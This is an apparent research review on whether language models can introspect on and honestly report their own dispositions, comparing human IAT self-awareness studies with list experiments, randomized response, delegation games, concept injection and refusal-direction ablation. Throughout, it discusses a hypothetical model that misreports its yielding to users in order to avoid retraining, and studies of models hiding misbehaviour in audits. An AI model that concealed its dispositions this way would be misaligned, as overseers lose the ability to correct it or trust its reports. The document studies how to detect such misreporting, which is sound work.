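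Scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. *Tell Me Your Biases* (Gödderz, 2023) cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues that found an average correlation of 0.24. *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation* (Nosek) found a correlation of 0.36 across 57 pairs of things, with large differences between topics. Many researchers concluded that the IAT measures attitudes people don't know they have.

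As Gödderz points out, the correlation would have to be low if people were unaware of these attitudes, but a low correlation does not show that they are unaware. It could also be low because they are reluctant to admit the attitudes, because the measurements are noisy, or because the two measures cover different things. Someone may notice a colder reaction to one group and still report equal warmth towards both without lying, because they reject that reaction as a basis for judging people.

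In 2014, Hahn and colleagues showed people the pictures from five IATs, which compared, for example, Black with White people and children with adults, and asked them directly to predict their own results before taking the tests. According to Gödderz, each person's five predictions and five scores had an average correlation of 0.54 across four studies, compared with 0.20 for ordinary ratings of warmth towards the same groups. Most of what looked like unawareness had apparently come from asking for warmth ratings instead of predictions. Blandfort and Pawar already asked language models for direct predictions of this kind, so the choice of question can't account for as much of the mismatch they found.

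When people were compared with one another, the correlation between predictions and scores on a single IAT was lower, averaging 0.31. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, explain this partly by a reluctance to use harsh labels. If nearly everyone calls their bias "slight", the labels no longer show who is more biased, but each person's own predictions can still be in the right order. They tested this by asking students in Cologne to predict their IAT results for croissants, cake and other baked goods. The students predicted the pattern of their own results about as well as a comparison group had for social groups, but their predictions were better at showing where they stood relative to others. For similar IAT scores, people also tended to predict a "mild" preference between social groups but a "moderate" or "strong" one between foods. Reluctance can therefore distort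 the level of bias people report without changing the order of each person's reports, and a test of order can then detect introspective access that a test of level would miss.

The original finding has held up well within the same research group. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 studies that used the procedure, all run or supervised by the 2014 paper's first author, and estimated a within-person correlation of 0.56 after correction. The correlation was higher in laboratory studies (0.61) than in online studies (0.37).

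But people could also predict their scores accurately without introspection, by working from what they know about prejudice in their society. One way to check is to replace a person's predictions with those of a randomly chosen participant, much as Blandfort and Pawar did with other models. In Gödderz's earlier analysis of the 17 studies, people's own predictions were more accurate than the replacements in 16, significantly so in 12, but the replacements also did better than chance. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) got a similar result for gender stereotypes in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*.

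This check doesn't rule out that people infer their implicit attitudes from their own explicit opinions, which a stranger doesn't share. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, therefore gave people new attitudes in the laboratory, shifting their implicit and explicit evaluations in opposite directions. In four studies with 4,448 participants, predictions were either unrelated to implicit scores or accurate only for people whose two evaluations agreed. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports the same pattern from eight experiments with 6,794 participants. On average, people's predictions moved toward their explicit evaluations and away from their implicit ones. The standardized association between predictions and scores was 0.35 among people whose evaluations agreed and 0.06 among those whose evaluations diverged.

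These results are strong evidence that people infer their scores when they can, but weaker evidence that people have no access to long-held attitudes. A reaction created minutes earlier may be too faint to notice, and Gödderz argues that weak reactions are harder to detect. Gawronski and Corneille (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* and found strong evidence of unawareness "surprisingly scarce".

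The prediction task may also have changed what it was meant to measure. In six studies, Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases* found that people acknowledged more bias after predicting their IAT results, and that their explicit preferences moved closer to their implicit ones. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* takes this as a sign that people had not been fully aware of their reactions until the task made them pay attention. If that is right, the task raised *a*, not *w*, by giving people knowledge they did not have when they filled in the ordinary ratings. A new question put to a language model could do the same.

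## Making an admission less costly

Researchers can test for motivated misreporting by reducing the negative consequences of an admission and asking again. If the model was withholding, its discrimination should improve, meaning that its admissions should better distinguish true cases from false ones. If it lacks access, its admission rate may change, but its discrimination should not improve. When researchers study one model in many situations, they can use the correlation between its reported and measured rates in place of discrimination.

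Survey researchers and psychologists have several methods for getting honest answers about embarrassing subjects, but all of them rely on features of human respondents that language models may not share.

### Randomised response

People often refuse to answer questions about stigmatizing or incriminating matters, or answer evasively. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, trace one remedy to a 1965 article by Warner. Each respondent uses a random device, such as a spinner that only they can see. With probability *p* it tells them to say whether they belong to the sensitive group, and otherwise it tells them to say whether they are outside it. The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" without knowing which question the answer belongs to. If a share *π* of respondents belong to the group, *Cryptographic Randomized Response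 Techniques* gives the expected share of "yes" answers as

Pr(yes) = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*)

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and 46% of people say "yes". Then *π* = (0.46 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.4, so 40% belong to the group, although nobody has admitted belonging to it. In another version, the device sometimes forces a "yes". *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) explains that anyone who gives that answer can then blame the device.

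A language model has no spinner that only it can see. If the prompt supplies the random number, the model cannot check whether anyone recorded it, and if the model makes up the number, its choice may not be random. A bigger problem is that repeated runs all question the same respondent. A survey of 1,000 people can estimate how many evade tax without exposing anyone, but 1,000 runs of Model B would estimate exactly the figure that Model B has a reason to hide. A model that understood this would gain no protection from the method. It could still work on a model that treats each conversation as separate.

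Blandfort and Pawar tried randomised response and found a signal about yielding in only one model, a correlation of +0.47. To get it, they had to learn from other subjects whether to reverse the model's answers. The signal came from how often the model chose the deniable escape answer, not from honest, graded disclosure. A model with introspective access to where it yields might use that answer to conceal its yielding, more in some subjects than in others. But a model might also choose it whenever the exam questions look hard, which requires no such access.

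### The bogus pipeline

In another method, the bogus pipeline, researchers make lying seem futile by convincing participants that a machine can detect their true attitudes. *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found a reliable effect, consistent with people giving fewer socially desirable answers. The effect was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show.

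For a language model, the equivalent would be telling it that its developer has already measured how often it yields and will compare its answer with the measurement. The statement could even be true. If Model B misreports to avoid retraining, denying that it yields would no longer help it.

However, the statement also gives the model evidence about its behavior. A developer who measures yielding has probably found some, so Model A might raise its estimate without knowing anything more about itself. Researchers would have to make the same statement to models that don't yield and check whether they also falsely admit to yielding more often. Asking a model to guess the measured figure also complicates the comparison, because the model is then making a prediction instead of describing itself. In studies of implicit attitudes, that change alone made people's answers much more accurate.

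### A list experiment with numbers

In a list experiment, respondents say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. Half of them, chosen at random, see only harmless items. The rest see the same items plus a sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive item applies to.

Suppose researchers show Model B a list of four harmless habits, such as adding examples and ending with an offer of help, and ask how many it has. Over 100 runs, the average count is 2.1. In another 100 runs, they add "giving up a correct answer when a user objects without a reason" to the list, and the average rises to 2.5. The difference of 0.4 gives an estimate that Model B counts the added habit in 40% of runs, although it answers "never" when they ask about that habit directly.

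The estimate is noisy because the number of harmless habits reported also varies between runs. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points. A direct question answered "yes" in 40 of 100 runs would have a standard error of about 5 points. The list experiment would need roughly 2,500 runs per list to bring its margin of error (about two standard errors) down to 5 points.

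It also assumes that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how respondents count the others, and that they count the sensitive item truthfully. Privacy is supposed to make them truthful, but *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) points out that this privacy is imperfect. If all five items apply to someone, the only truthful answer is "five", which reveals that the sensitive item applies to them.

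Careless counting can look like a hidden admission. Kuhn and Vivyan (2021), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, analyse a case proposed by Ahlquist (2017), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, in which some respondents pick a number at random. With four items their average is 2, and with five it is 2.5, so they add a difference of 0.5 whatever the truth is. If a share *λ* of replies are random, the expected estimate is

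estimate = (1 − *λ*)*π* + 0.5*λ*

The table applies this to the two models and to a third that never yields. It assumes that Model B counts the sensitive item in 40% of its careful replies and that the other two never count it.

| Model | Direct question | List, careful counting | List, one reply in five random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, yields 40% and withholds it | 0% | 40% | 42% |
| Model A, yields 40% and lacks access | 0% | 0% | 10% |
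| A model that never yields | 0% | 0% | 10% |

In the last column, counting errors explain Model A's apparent admission of something it denied when asked directly, since the model that never yields shows the same 10%.

Kuhn and Vivyan found this pattern in people. They ran list experiments on not voting in the 2017 elections in New Zealand and London, then checked official records to see who had voted. Both lists gave higher estimates of non-voting than a direct question did, but the increase came from people who had voted. Non-voters were no more forthcoming on the lists, although researchers would normally take higher estimates as a sign of franker answers. The direct question had less error overall.

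There may also be less distortion to uncover than researchers expect. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, pooled 30 years of list experiments to estimate how much sensitivity bias distorts direct answers. The bias was often under 10 percentage points, about what one random reply in five would produce in the table.

### Two list experiments on language models

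List experiments on language models have given conflicting results. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave three models a list of four factual statements, two true (such as "Dolphins are mammals") and two false (such as "The Earth is flat"). Longer lists added a statement that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". The models said how many statements they agreed with, 100 times per list. A placebo list instead added "The Sun rises in the West", which should leave the count unchanged.

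With the list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed some approval of all four sensitive statements, while GPT-5 showed some approval only of the one on mass surveillance. The placebo had no detectable effect on any model. When Chupilkin asked for a direct yes or no, Sonnet approved none of the statements, and Gemini and GPT-5 approved only the one on mass surveillance. So the list showed approval that Sonnet and Gemini did not express directly, but both methods gave the same result for GPT-5.

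Blandfort and Pawar asked models how many of a list of behaviours they would engage in, with 100 runs per condition. This took about half of the model calls they used for predictions. The estimates were unrelated to the models' measured behaviour.

| | List experiment on attitudes | List experiment on dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Approval of four statements | Yielding, picking wrong answers for points, breaking airline policy, using forbidden tools |
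| Models | Three leading models | Six small or medium-sized models |
| Outcome | Level of approval | Correlation with measured behaviour |
| Check | Placebo statement | The behaviour itself |
| Result | Approval of one to four statements, depending on the model | +0.00 (95% interval −0.09 to +0.10) |

The two results don't contradict each other, because Chupilkin measured something like an admission rate, while Blandfort and Pawar measured something like discrimination, meaning how well admissions track behavior. Even for a single disposition, a list could make a model admit more in every situation without its admissions matching what it does.

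Reporting an attitude also requires different access from reporting a disposition. To judge whether torture can sometimes be justified, a model only has to evaluate the statement. To say how often it yields, it needs information about its behaviour across many conversations. If models can form the judgement but lack the information, a deniable question would reveal hidden attitudes but no hidden rates. This would reconcile the studies, but Chupilkin's experiment cannot show that the approval in the lists is more genuine than the direct answers, because there is no measured rate to check an attitude against.

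Counting errors are a rival explanation for Chupilkin's result. The placebo makes random counting errors unlikely, since they would have raised the placebo count too. But it doesn't rule out errors specific to the sensitive statements. The placebo, "The Sun rises in the West", is plainly false, while a statement that something "can sometimes be justified" is a weak claim that a model could accept or reject depending on how it reads "sometimes". A better placebo would be a harmless claim that is just as debatable, such as "Breaking a promise can sometimes be justified". If models accepted it more often in lists than in direct answers, the format rather than concealment would be responsible.

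The list also gave the models little privacy. Two of the four factual statements are true, so a model that counts correctly answers "two" for those alone. If it answers "three" when the sensitive statement is added, anyone can tell that it agreed with that statement. A model hiding its approval to avoid consequences would still have had reason to do so. A trained habit of not endorsing torture in words could explain the gap more easily, because giving a number may not trigger it.

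Part of the gap may also come from how Chupilkin counts approval. The models also rated each statement from 0 to 100, and Chupilkin treats only average ratings above 50 as clear approval, whereas any increase reliably above zero counts in the list experiment. A model that includes a statement in 30% of its counts and gives it an average rating of 30 could therefore count as approving only in the list experiment, even though it has not obviously contradicted itself.

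Blandfort and Pawar's null result is weaker evidence of missing access than it would be if the model had reported a rate for each subject. A person either voted or didn't, so each respondent has a correct count. But a model that yields 20% of the time in algebra and 45% in law could truthfully leave "I would change my answer" out of its count in both subjects, since it usually wouldn't. Its counts would then not differ between the subjects even if it knew both rates.

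### Informal and explicit wording

Blandfort and Pawar also varied the tone of their direct questions. Some versions were informal or used slang, and one added that "models do this all the time". They asked Llama-3.3-70B about yielding and Llama 4 Maverick about forbidden tools. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| Wording | Yielding, 34 subjects | Forbidden tools, 23 conditions |
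|---|---|---|
| Formal | Always 0% | Always 0% |
| Very formal | Always 0% | −0.22 (3 answers above zero) |
| Plain and friendly | Always 0% | Always 0% |
| Informal | −0.22 (nearly constant) | Always 0% |
| Slang | −0.02 | +0.37 (1 answer above zero) |
| Slang, with the remark | −0.09 | +0.47 (9 answers above zero) |

The +0.47 correlation is what we would expect from motivated misreporting. When the wording made the behaviour sound normal, Maverick no longer denied it in every condition, and its admissions partly matched what it did. Its answers were also stable when the researchers repeated the questions. But with only 23 conditions, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly +0.07 to +0.74, and this was the best result from several wordings. With other models, the same prompt produced flat denial or noise.

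Even a genuine +0.47 wouldn't show that Maverick has access to its own disposition. It might only have stopped suppressing general information about which situations tempt AI models. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare its answers about itself with its answers about a generic agent.

The results from the other wordings fit missing access better. Blandfort and Pawar pushed models towards non-zero answers, for instance by discouraging zeros or mentioning a typical rate. The more non-zero answers this produced, the less the answers correlated with behaviour. A model without access would respond like this, because the pressure would make it guess more often but not more accurately. Promising anonymity and asking in the third person did not change the denials.

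A model can compare two situations without admitting how often it misbehaves. When Blandfort and Pawar described two situations and asked in which one the model was more likely to misbehave, its choices correlated with behaviour at +0.22 across evaluations, compared with +0.04 for direct self-reports. On forbidden tools, where every model always answered 0% to the direct question, the correlation was +0.21. The comparison may have revealed knowledge that the models withheld when asked directly, but ranking two situations may also simply be easier than estimating a rate. Answers to a question about AI agents in general correlated with behaviour about as well on forbidden tools (+0.26).

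Calling the behaviour misconduct had the opposite effect. In the evaluation that rewards wrong answers, the fuller description cut a Gemini model's average prediction from 75% to 0%. It also reduced the number of different answers Maverick gave across the conditions from 14 to two. The same kind of description slightly improved predictions of exam accuracy, where there was nothing discreditable to admit.

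The drop could reflect a stronger reason to avoid admitting the behaviour, a new guess about what an AI assistant would do, or a trained denial that certain words trigger. The answers before the drop are more informative. The Gemini model was then predicting that it would usually pick the high-scoring wrong option, so it apparently had little reason to avoid an admission. If the six models had known their rates, they had a good opportunity to report them accurately, but their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only +0.18 on average. The rates did follow a clear pattern, since the average behaviour of other models predicted them at +0.85. Withholding does not easily explain why admissions made so freely were so inaccurate.

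### Stated payoffs

Researchers can also tell a model the expected reward for each answer. In the audit-rule study by Zhang and colleagues, where models switched between hiding and truthful reporting, the prompt told them to maximize their reward and listed ready-made reports, including the truthful one, with the expected reward beside each. A model could therefore find the report with the highest expected reward just by comparing numbers.

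When Zhang and colleagues removed the numbers and only described how the checks worked, the models chose the truthful report much less often. So models can respond strongly to an incentive stated in the prompt and still fail to work out the same incentive from a description. A test of introspective access would also have to replace the menu of reports with ratings the model writes itself under each payoff rule. The researchers would then check whether the ratings became more accurate when the rule rewarded honesty.

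### When lowering the cost changes nothing

A model might not believe that an admission has become harmless. A developer could write "Your answer will not affect your training" in a prompt whether or not it was true. Even a model that has been told an admission is harmless may keep misreporting. Ren and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o sometimes failed to admit a lie afterwards because it was still playing the role its instructions had given it.

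Researchers can check for this by trying the method on a harmless habit that the model describes accurately. They could tell the model that admitting the habit will lead to retraining, and see whether it starts to deny having the habit. If it does, they can remove the threat and see whether the accurate report returns. If the model passes this check but still denies yielding when nothing is at stake, the stakes probably aren't the reason. If the threat has no effect, researchers can learn little about the model's motives from its answers about yielding.

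A new wording can also change what the model is being asked. "Models do this all the time" makes an admission less embarrassing, but it also states that the behaviour is common. Slang may suggest a different kind of conversation, in which the model would behave differently. Models known to lack the trait are a control here too, because any increase in their admissions must come from the wording.

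Trained denial is harder to rule out because it can persist even when the model is promised that an admission is harmless. A null result therefore fits both missing access and trained denial. An improvement in discrimination is good evidence of withholding, provided the new question adds no information. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their changes to incentives cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

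Most of their tests also changed the wording of the question but not the real consequences of an admission. If denial is a trained habit, it should depend mainly on the wording, whereas if it is strategic, it should depend mainly on the consequences. An experiment could vary the two separately. If only the wording changed the model's answers, trained denial would be the better explanation, even for a model whose admissions had become accurate.

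## Unreported self-knowledge in behaviour and activations

If a model answers "never" however researchers word the question, they can look in its behaviour or activations for knowledge it hasn't reported.

Suppose a developer lets Model B hand any exam question to a second model that never yields to users, and scores the pair on their final answers. Model B still reports that it never yields, but most of the questions it hands over are ones on which it would have yielded. To select them, it must use some information about its own yielding, so that information is present in the network. If Model A handed over questions at random, its choices would provide no such evidence.

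### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, built a game to test whether a model can tell what it knows. The idea comes from experiments on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can skip a trial when they are unsure.

Ackerman first has each model answer all the questions and records which ones it gets right. The model then sees 50 practice questions with a teammate's results. On each question after that, it either answers or delegates to the teammate. Its goal is to get as many right answers for the team as possible, so it should keep the questions it knows. Ackerman measures how well it does this by correlating its decisions with whether it had answered the same questions correctly before, controlling for topic, length and other visible features of the questions.

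Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. It came close to 0.5 for the best model when Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of the model's probabilities over the answer options, which is a fairer test because a model can be confident and wrong. Newer models generally did better, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

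Models can also have information about their own abilities and fail to use it. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves instead of delegating them, and some models delegated too little even when their teammate had a perfect record. Ackerman attributes this partly to habits from training. A model that delegates badly may therefore still have information about its weaknesses.

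A model could also delegate well without self-knowledge, by recognizing questions that are hard for language models in general. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of how hard a question is predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. Ackerman controlled for difficulty partly by asking models how many college-educated people would know the answer, but people and language models can find different questions hard. Other models' results on the same questions would be a better control, as in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

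A model might also delegate a task because it learned in training that it is bad at, for example, chemistry. *Introspection in LLMs: A Proposal for How to Think About It* would not call this introspection, because it excludes memories the model merely retrieves. The distinction matters less for judging a denial, because a model that acts on a memorized weakness still has the information.

### The Second Chance Game

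In Ackerman's other game, the model sees a question it has already answered, but not its answer. Ackerman tells the model that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because any new prompt changes some answers, Ackerman compares the results with a neutral version, which tells the model that its earlier answer was "lost in transmission".

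Many models changed their answers more often than in the neutral version, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible improvement. Some could have done this without predicting themselves, by choosing an implausible option or answering more randomly. Ackerman checked whether the new answer tended to be the model's original second choice, as self-prediction would imply, and whether the model's answers had become more random. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both question sets where the checks were possible.

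Even for these models, one result fits self-prediction poorly. A model that simulates its earlier answer should most easily avoid the answers it was most confident in, but models changed their uncertain answers more often.

### From acting on a fact to reporting it

The Delegate Game shows that information about a model's confidence can affect its decisions. For the model to be able to report that confidence, the information must also affect what it writes about itself, which may require a different mechanism.

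An unsure model might delegate without representing its uncertainty, because its probability would be spread thinly over the answer options, leaving "delegate" as the most likely single choice. Ackerman made this explanation less likely by showing that models could also succeed when they output only the decision to answer or delegate. Even then, a model's information about its uncertainty only has to affect a choice between two words. The explanations that Claude Opus 4.1 volunteered for its decisions contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, so they probably didn't describe what produced the decisions.

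*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such gaps. In it, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that language models keep a limited set of representations available for report and flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If yielding is automatic, Model A could pass on exactly the right questions and still sincerely answer "never".

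A model's report and its decision can also share a source and both be poor guides to the truth. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model's stated confidence predicts its later behaviour better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Such a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to stand by an answer, so someone who reads it as the probability that the answer is correct will be misled, even though the model has hidden nothing.

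If a model acts on a fact about itself but denies that fact, it has some information about it, unlike Model A, which has none. It may still have less access than Model B, so researchers still have to find out whether the information reaches the process that produces the denial.

### Concept injection

That process is easier to study when researchers control exactly what there is to report. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced concept injection for this purpose in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model can learn from training data how introspective agents talk, but not which concept a researcher has just injected.

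Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, describe the procedure in detail. To get a vector for "bread", they record the activations while the model reads "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words. They tell the model that they will inject a thought in half of the trials. Then they add the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about. A second language model grades the reply on two points:

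- **Detection:** the model says that it notices an injected thought.
- **Identification:** it names the right concept.

Detection is the more interesting result because a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the claim that someone has injected a thought. The vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the injection.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of Lindsey's trials, with almost no false alarms. Macar and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma3-27B, which detected 38.2% of injections on average across 500 concepts. Its detection rate ranged from 100% for garlic to 0% for silk, mirrors and irony.

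In one of the irony trials, the model said it detected nothing, then remarked that the situation made it feel like a character in a philosophical joke. The injection had influenced its response even though it denied detecting one. The model had no evident reason to conceal irony, so this looks like an effect on behaviour that did not inform its self-report.

### Why the default answer is "No"

Macar and colleagues found features in Gemma (patterns of activity that researchers can isolate) that push the answer towards "No", which they call gates. The gates are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many earlier features, each sensitive to certain kinds of disturbance, which together suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model answers "Yes".

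To check that the gates matter, the researchers injected concepts but reset the gates to their level without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish it. With the gates reset, the model named the right concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% without the reset, so it could often name a concept that it would have denied detecting.

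The gates keep the answer at "No" until there is enough evidence. This resembles concealment, but it is also how a detector with a high threshold would behave. Injecting a concept the model rarely detects suppresses the gates less, so the failures seem to come from weak evidence rather than from a step that recognizes the true answer and blocks it.

Training also did not simply silence an ability that the model had from the start. The base version of Gemma, which had only learned to continue text, claimed to detect an injection about as often without one as with one. Macar and colleagues then tested versions of OLMo-3.1-32B saved at different stages of training. The version trained to imitate good responses still couldn't tell injections from control trials. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. When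 the researchers ran DPO themselves with the preferences randomly shuffled, the ability almost vanished.

### Removing refusal

Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests and, in many cases, to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit of denial was suppressing true detections. They computed the direction in Gemma's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and removed it. Earlier work had linked this direction to refusal.

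| Version of Gemma3-27B | Injection strength | Says "yes" with an injection | Says "yes" without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 to 4 | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Released chat model | 2 | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Chat model without the refusal direction | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The difference between the two rates rose from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points. The share of injections that the model both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Removing refusal also helped in four other models, though much less in OLMo, while removing a random direction generally didn't.

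They then trained five chat models on pairs of responses in which the better one affirmed internal states and the worse one denied them. In the most reliable version, the better response made only the modest claim that the model has a functional counterpart of a feeling. This version improved detection in all five models and kept false alarms near zero. The improvement came from training against the denial itself. Training the models to sound emotional caused many false alarms, and training them to hedge had no effect.

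Finally, they used 400 concepts to train a single vector, which they added to Gemma's activations in every trial. On 100 other concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 points without any false alarms. The vector is the same with and without an injection, so the model must use its own activations to detect which trials contain one.

By the standard of the previous tests, an improvement in discrimination with no new information suggests withholding. But the formula *H* − *F* = *aw* assumes that a model either has the information or lacks it. If the evidence comes in degrees, a lower threshold can produce the same improvement. Psychologists measure how well someone detects a signal, separately from how readily they say "yes", with

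*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a rate into a position on a normal curve. Without the refusal direction, Gemma's *d*′ is 0.35 − (−1.45), or about 1.8. If the released model had the same *d*′ and detected 10.8% of injections, it would give false alarms in about 0.1% of control trials, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.0% in the table. So both versions could have had equally good evidence, with one needing much more of it before saying "yes". This is only a rough calculation, because detection varies so much between concepts.

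That supports the view that the released model underreports what it detects, and a trained habit of denial could be keeping its threshold high. It does not show that the denials are motivated misreporting, because none of these interventions changed the consequences of an admission for the model. Some of the improvement after removing the refusal direction may also reflect new access rather than a lifted restriction. In the altered model, some features that normally carry evidence of an injection became less closely related to detection, which led Macar and colleagues to suggest that the change had opened other routes for the evidence.

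### What else the refusal direction changes

Claims about consciousness show why false alarms matter. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Keeling (2026) found that safety training makes models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves, as well as to animals and natural objects, and lowers their expressed spiritual belief. Removing the refusal direction reversed these effects and made the models' survey answers about religion, moral values, hope and well-being more like people's.

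A model can't tell by introspection whether a dog or a river has a mind. If an intervention changes the model's answers about dogs and rivers as well as its answer about itself, "I am conscious" is not clearly an admission that refusal had suppressed. The intervention may just make the model write more like a person. Concept injection is less vulnerable to this problem because researchers know which trials contain an injection, and a general shift towards human-like answers wouldn't help the model identify those trials.

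Targeting a direction for honesty or deception instead of refusal may not work better. In the nearest comparable result, Sheshadri and colleagues added an honesty vector to the AuditBench models, and it produced false admissions.

### Rival explanations for detection

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a gap between the internal signals and the answers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept only while the model read the first part of a conversation, then asked about it afterwards. When they converted the activations at intermediate layers directly into words, signs of detection appeared in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones. Rubin and colleagues had likewise used probes to find information in OLMo that did not reach its answers.

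The researchers suggest three causes for the drop, none of which they tested. Training may have penalized the model for unusual claims about itself. The model may have learned from ordinary text that AI assistants don't introspect. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no". Only the first involves a penalty for admissions, and the second is closer to generic self-description.

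When the prompt explained how introspection might work in such a model, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. A post about the work, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, reports that incorrect, vague and even poetic descriptions shifted the model's answers by similar amounts. A wrong explanation can't teach a model how to read its own activations, but it can make "yes" seem a more appropriate reply, so the model may have needed less evidence to give it.

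Some critics doubt that there is any detection to suppress. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Godet on a Mistral model, in which injections pushed the answer towards "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. If an injection only disturbs the model and makes its default "no" less certain, the model will answer "yes" more often in trials with an injection, even without detecting it. Removing refusal could then raise the measured detection rate by moving the model closer to "yes" before the injection.

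Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Godet later got above-chance results on a task without yes-or-no answers. And if injections only pushed the model along one "yes" direction, a vector and its exact opposite shouldn't both trigger detection, but in Gemma both did in 23.3% of pairs built from concepts that the model usually detects. Both findings are compatible with a weaker objection, that models detect a disturbance without recognizing it as internal. Singh and colleagues argued for this objection after models confused injections with manipulated prompts.

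The effect also varies across models. *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no detection in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training. The results from Gemma and Qwen also indicate that post-training matters, but they show that the ability is not limited to Anthropic's models. Llama's null result could also come from a strong tendency to answer "no".

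*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) is the broadest check so far. Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined the relationship between accurate answers and models' denials of having mental states, and tested how much could be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which weakens the overall case for it. Only developers can examine the internals of the most promising candidates, so Shiller puts the burden on those companies to show that their models are different.

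Trained denial therefore remains a plausible cause of some false "no" answers, in some models, to one artificial question. An injected concept is also a brief disturbance, unlike a yielding rate, so even if Gemma can detect a vector for garlic, it may have no way to detect how often it gives in to users.

### Two checkpoints that decide alike

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau study a set of preferences that governs many choices, which is closer to a disposition. They reuse Plunkett and colleagues' task, in which a model learns imaginary people's preferences from their choices alone. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines that differ in five features, such as noise and price. The weight he gives each feature is a random number from −100 to 100, so it can't be inferred from common sense.

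They trained Qwen3-32B through an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. In separate conversations, they had the model make choices and asked it to report the five weights. From the choices, they calculated the weights it was actually using. They saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training:

| Training steps | Correlation of the model's choices with the intended weights | Correlation of its reports with its choices |
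|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At 1,000 steps, the model already chose well but described its choices poorly. By 3,000 steps it described them accurately, although nobody had trained it on reports. The early checkpoint is a clear example of a model using information it mostly can't report, since it has no evident motive to hide how much an imaginary person cares about noise.

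To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the adapter from the 64 layers one after another. Both choices and reports depended on layers five or six places earlier in the later checkpoint than in the early one. They suggest that the model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the model's existing machinery for describing things to use it. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model with 40 layers, normally learned the choices but not the reports. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. On this account, the early checkpoint lacks introspective access because the information arrives too late in the computation.

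### Comparing the computations for choosing and reporting

If an accurate reporter draws on the same information for its choices and its reports, the same parts of the network should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of new adapters. They trained both adapters in each pair on the same new person with the same data, one on top of the early checkpoint and the other on top of the late one. They kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well (at least 0.9) but one reported accurately (above 0.9) and the other did not (below 0.3).

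For each adapter, they calculated an attribution similarity:

1. Turn the adapter's outputs up gradually from zero to full strength while the model makes choices, and estimate how much each part contributes to the change in the model's answers.
2. Do the same while it reports its weights.
3. Treat the two sets of contributions as vectors and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the same parts contribute in the same proportions, and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

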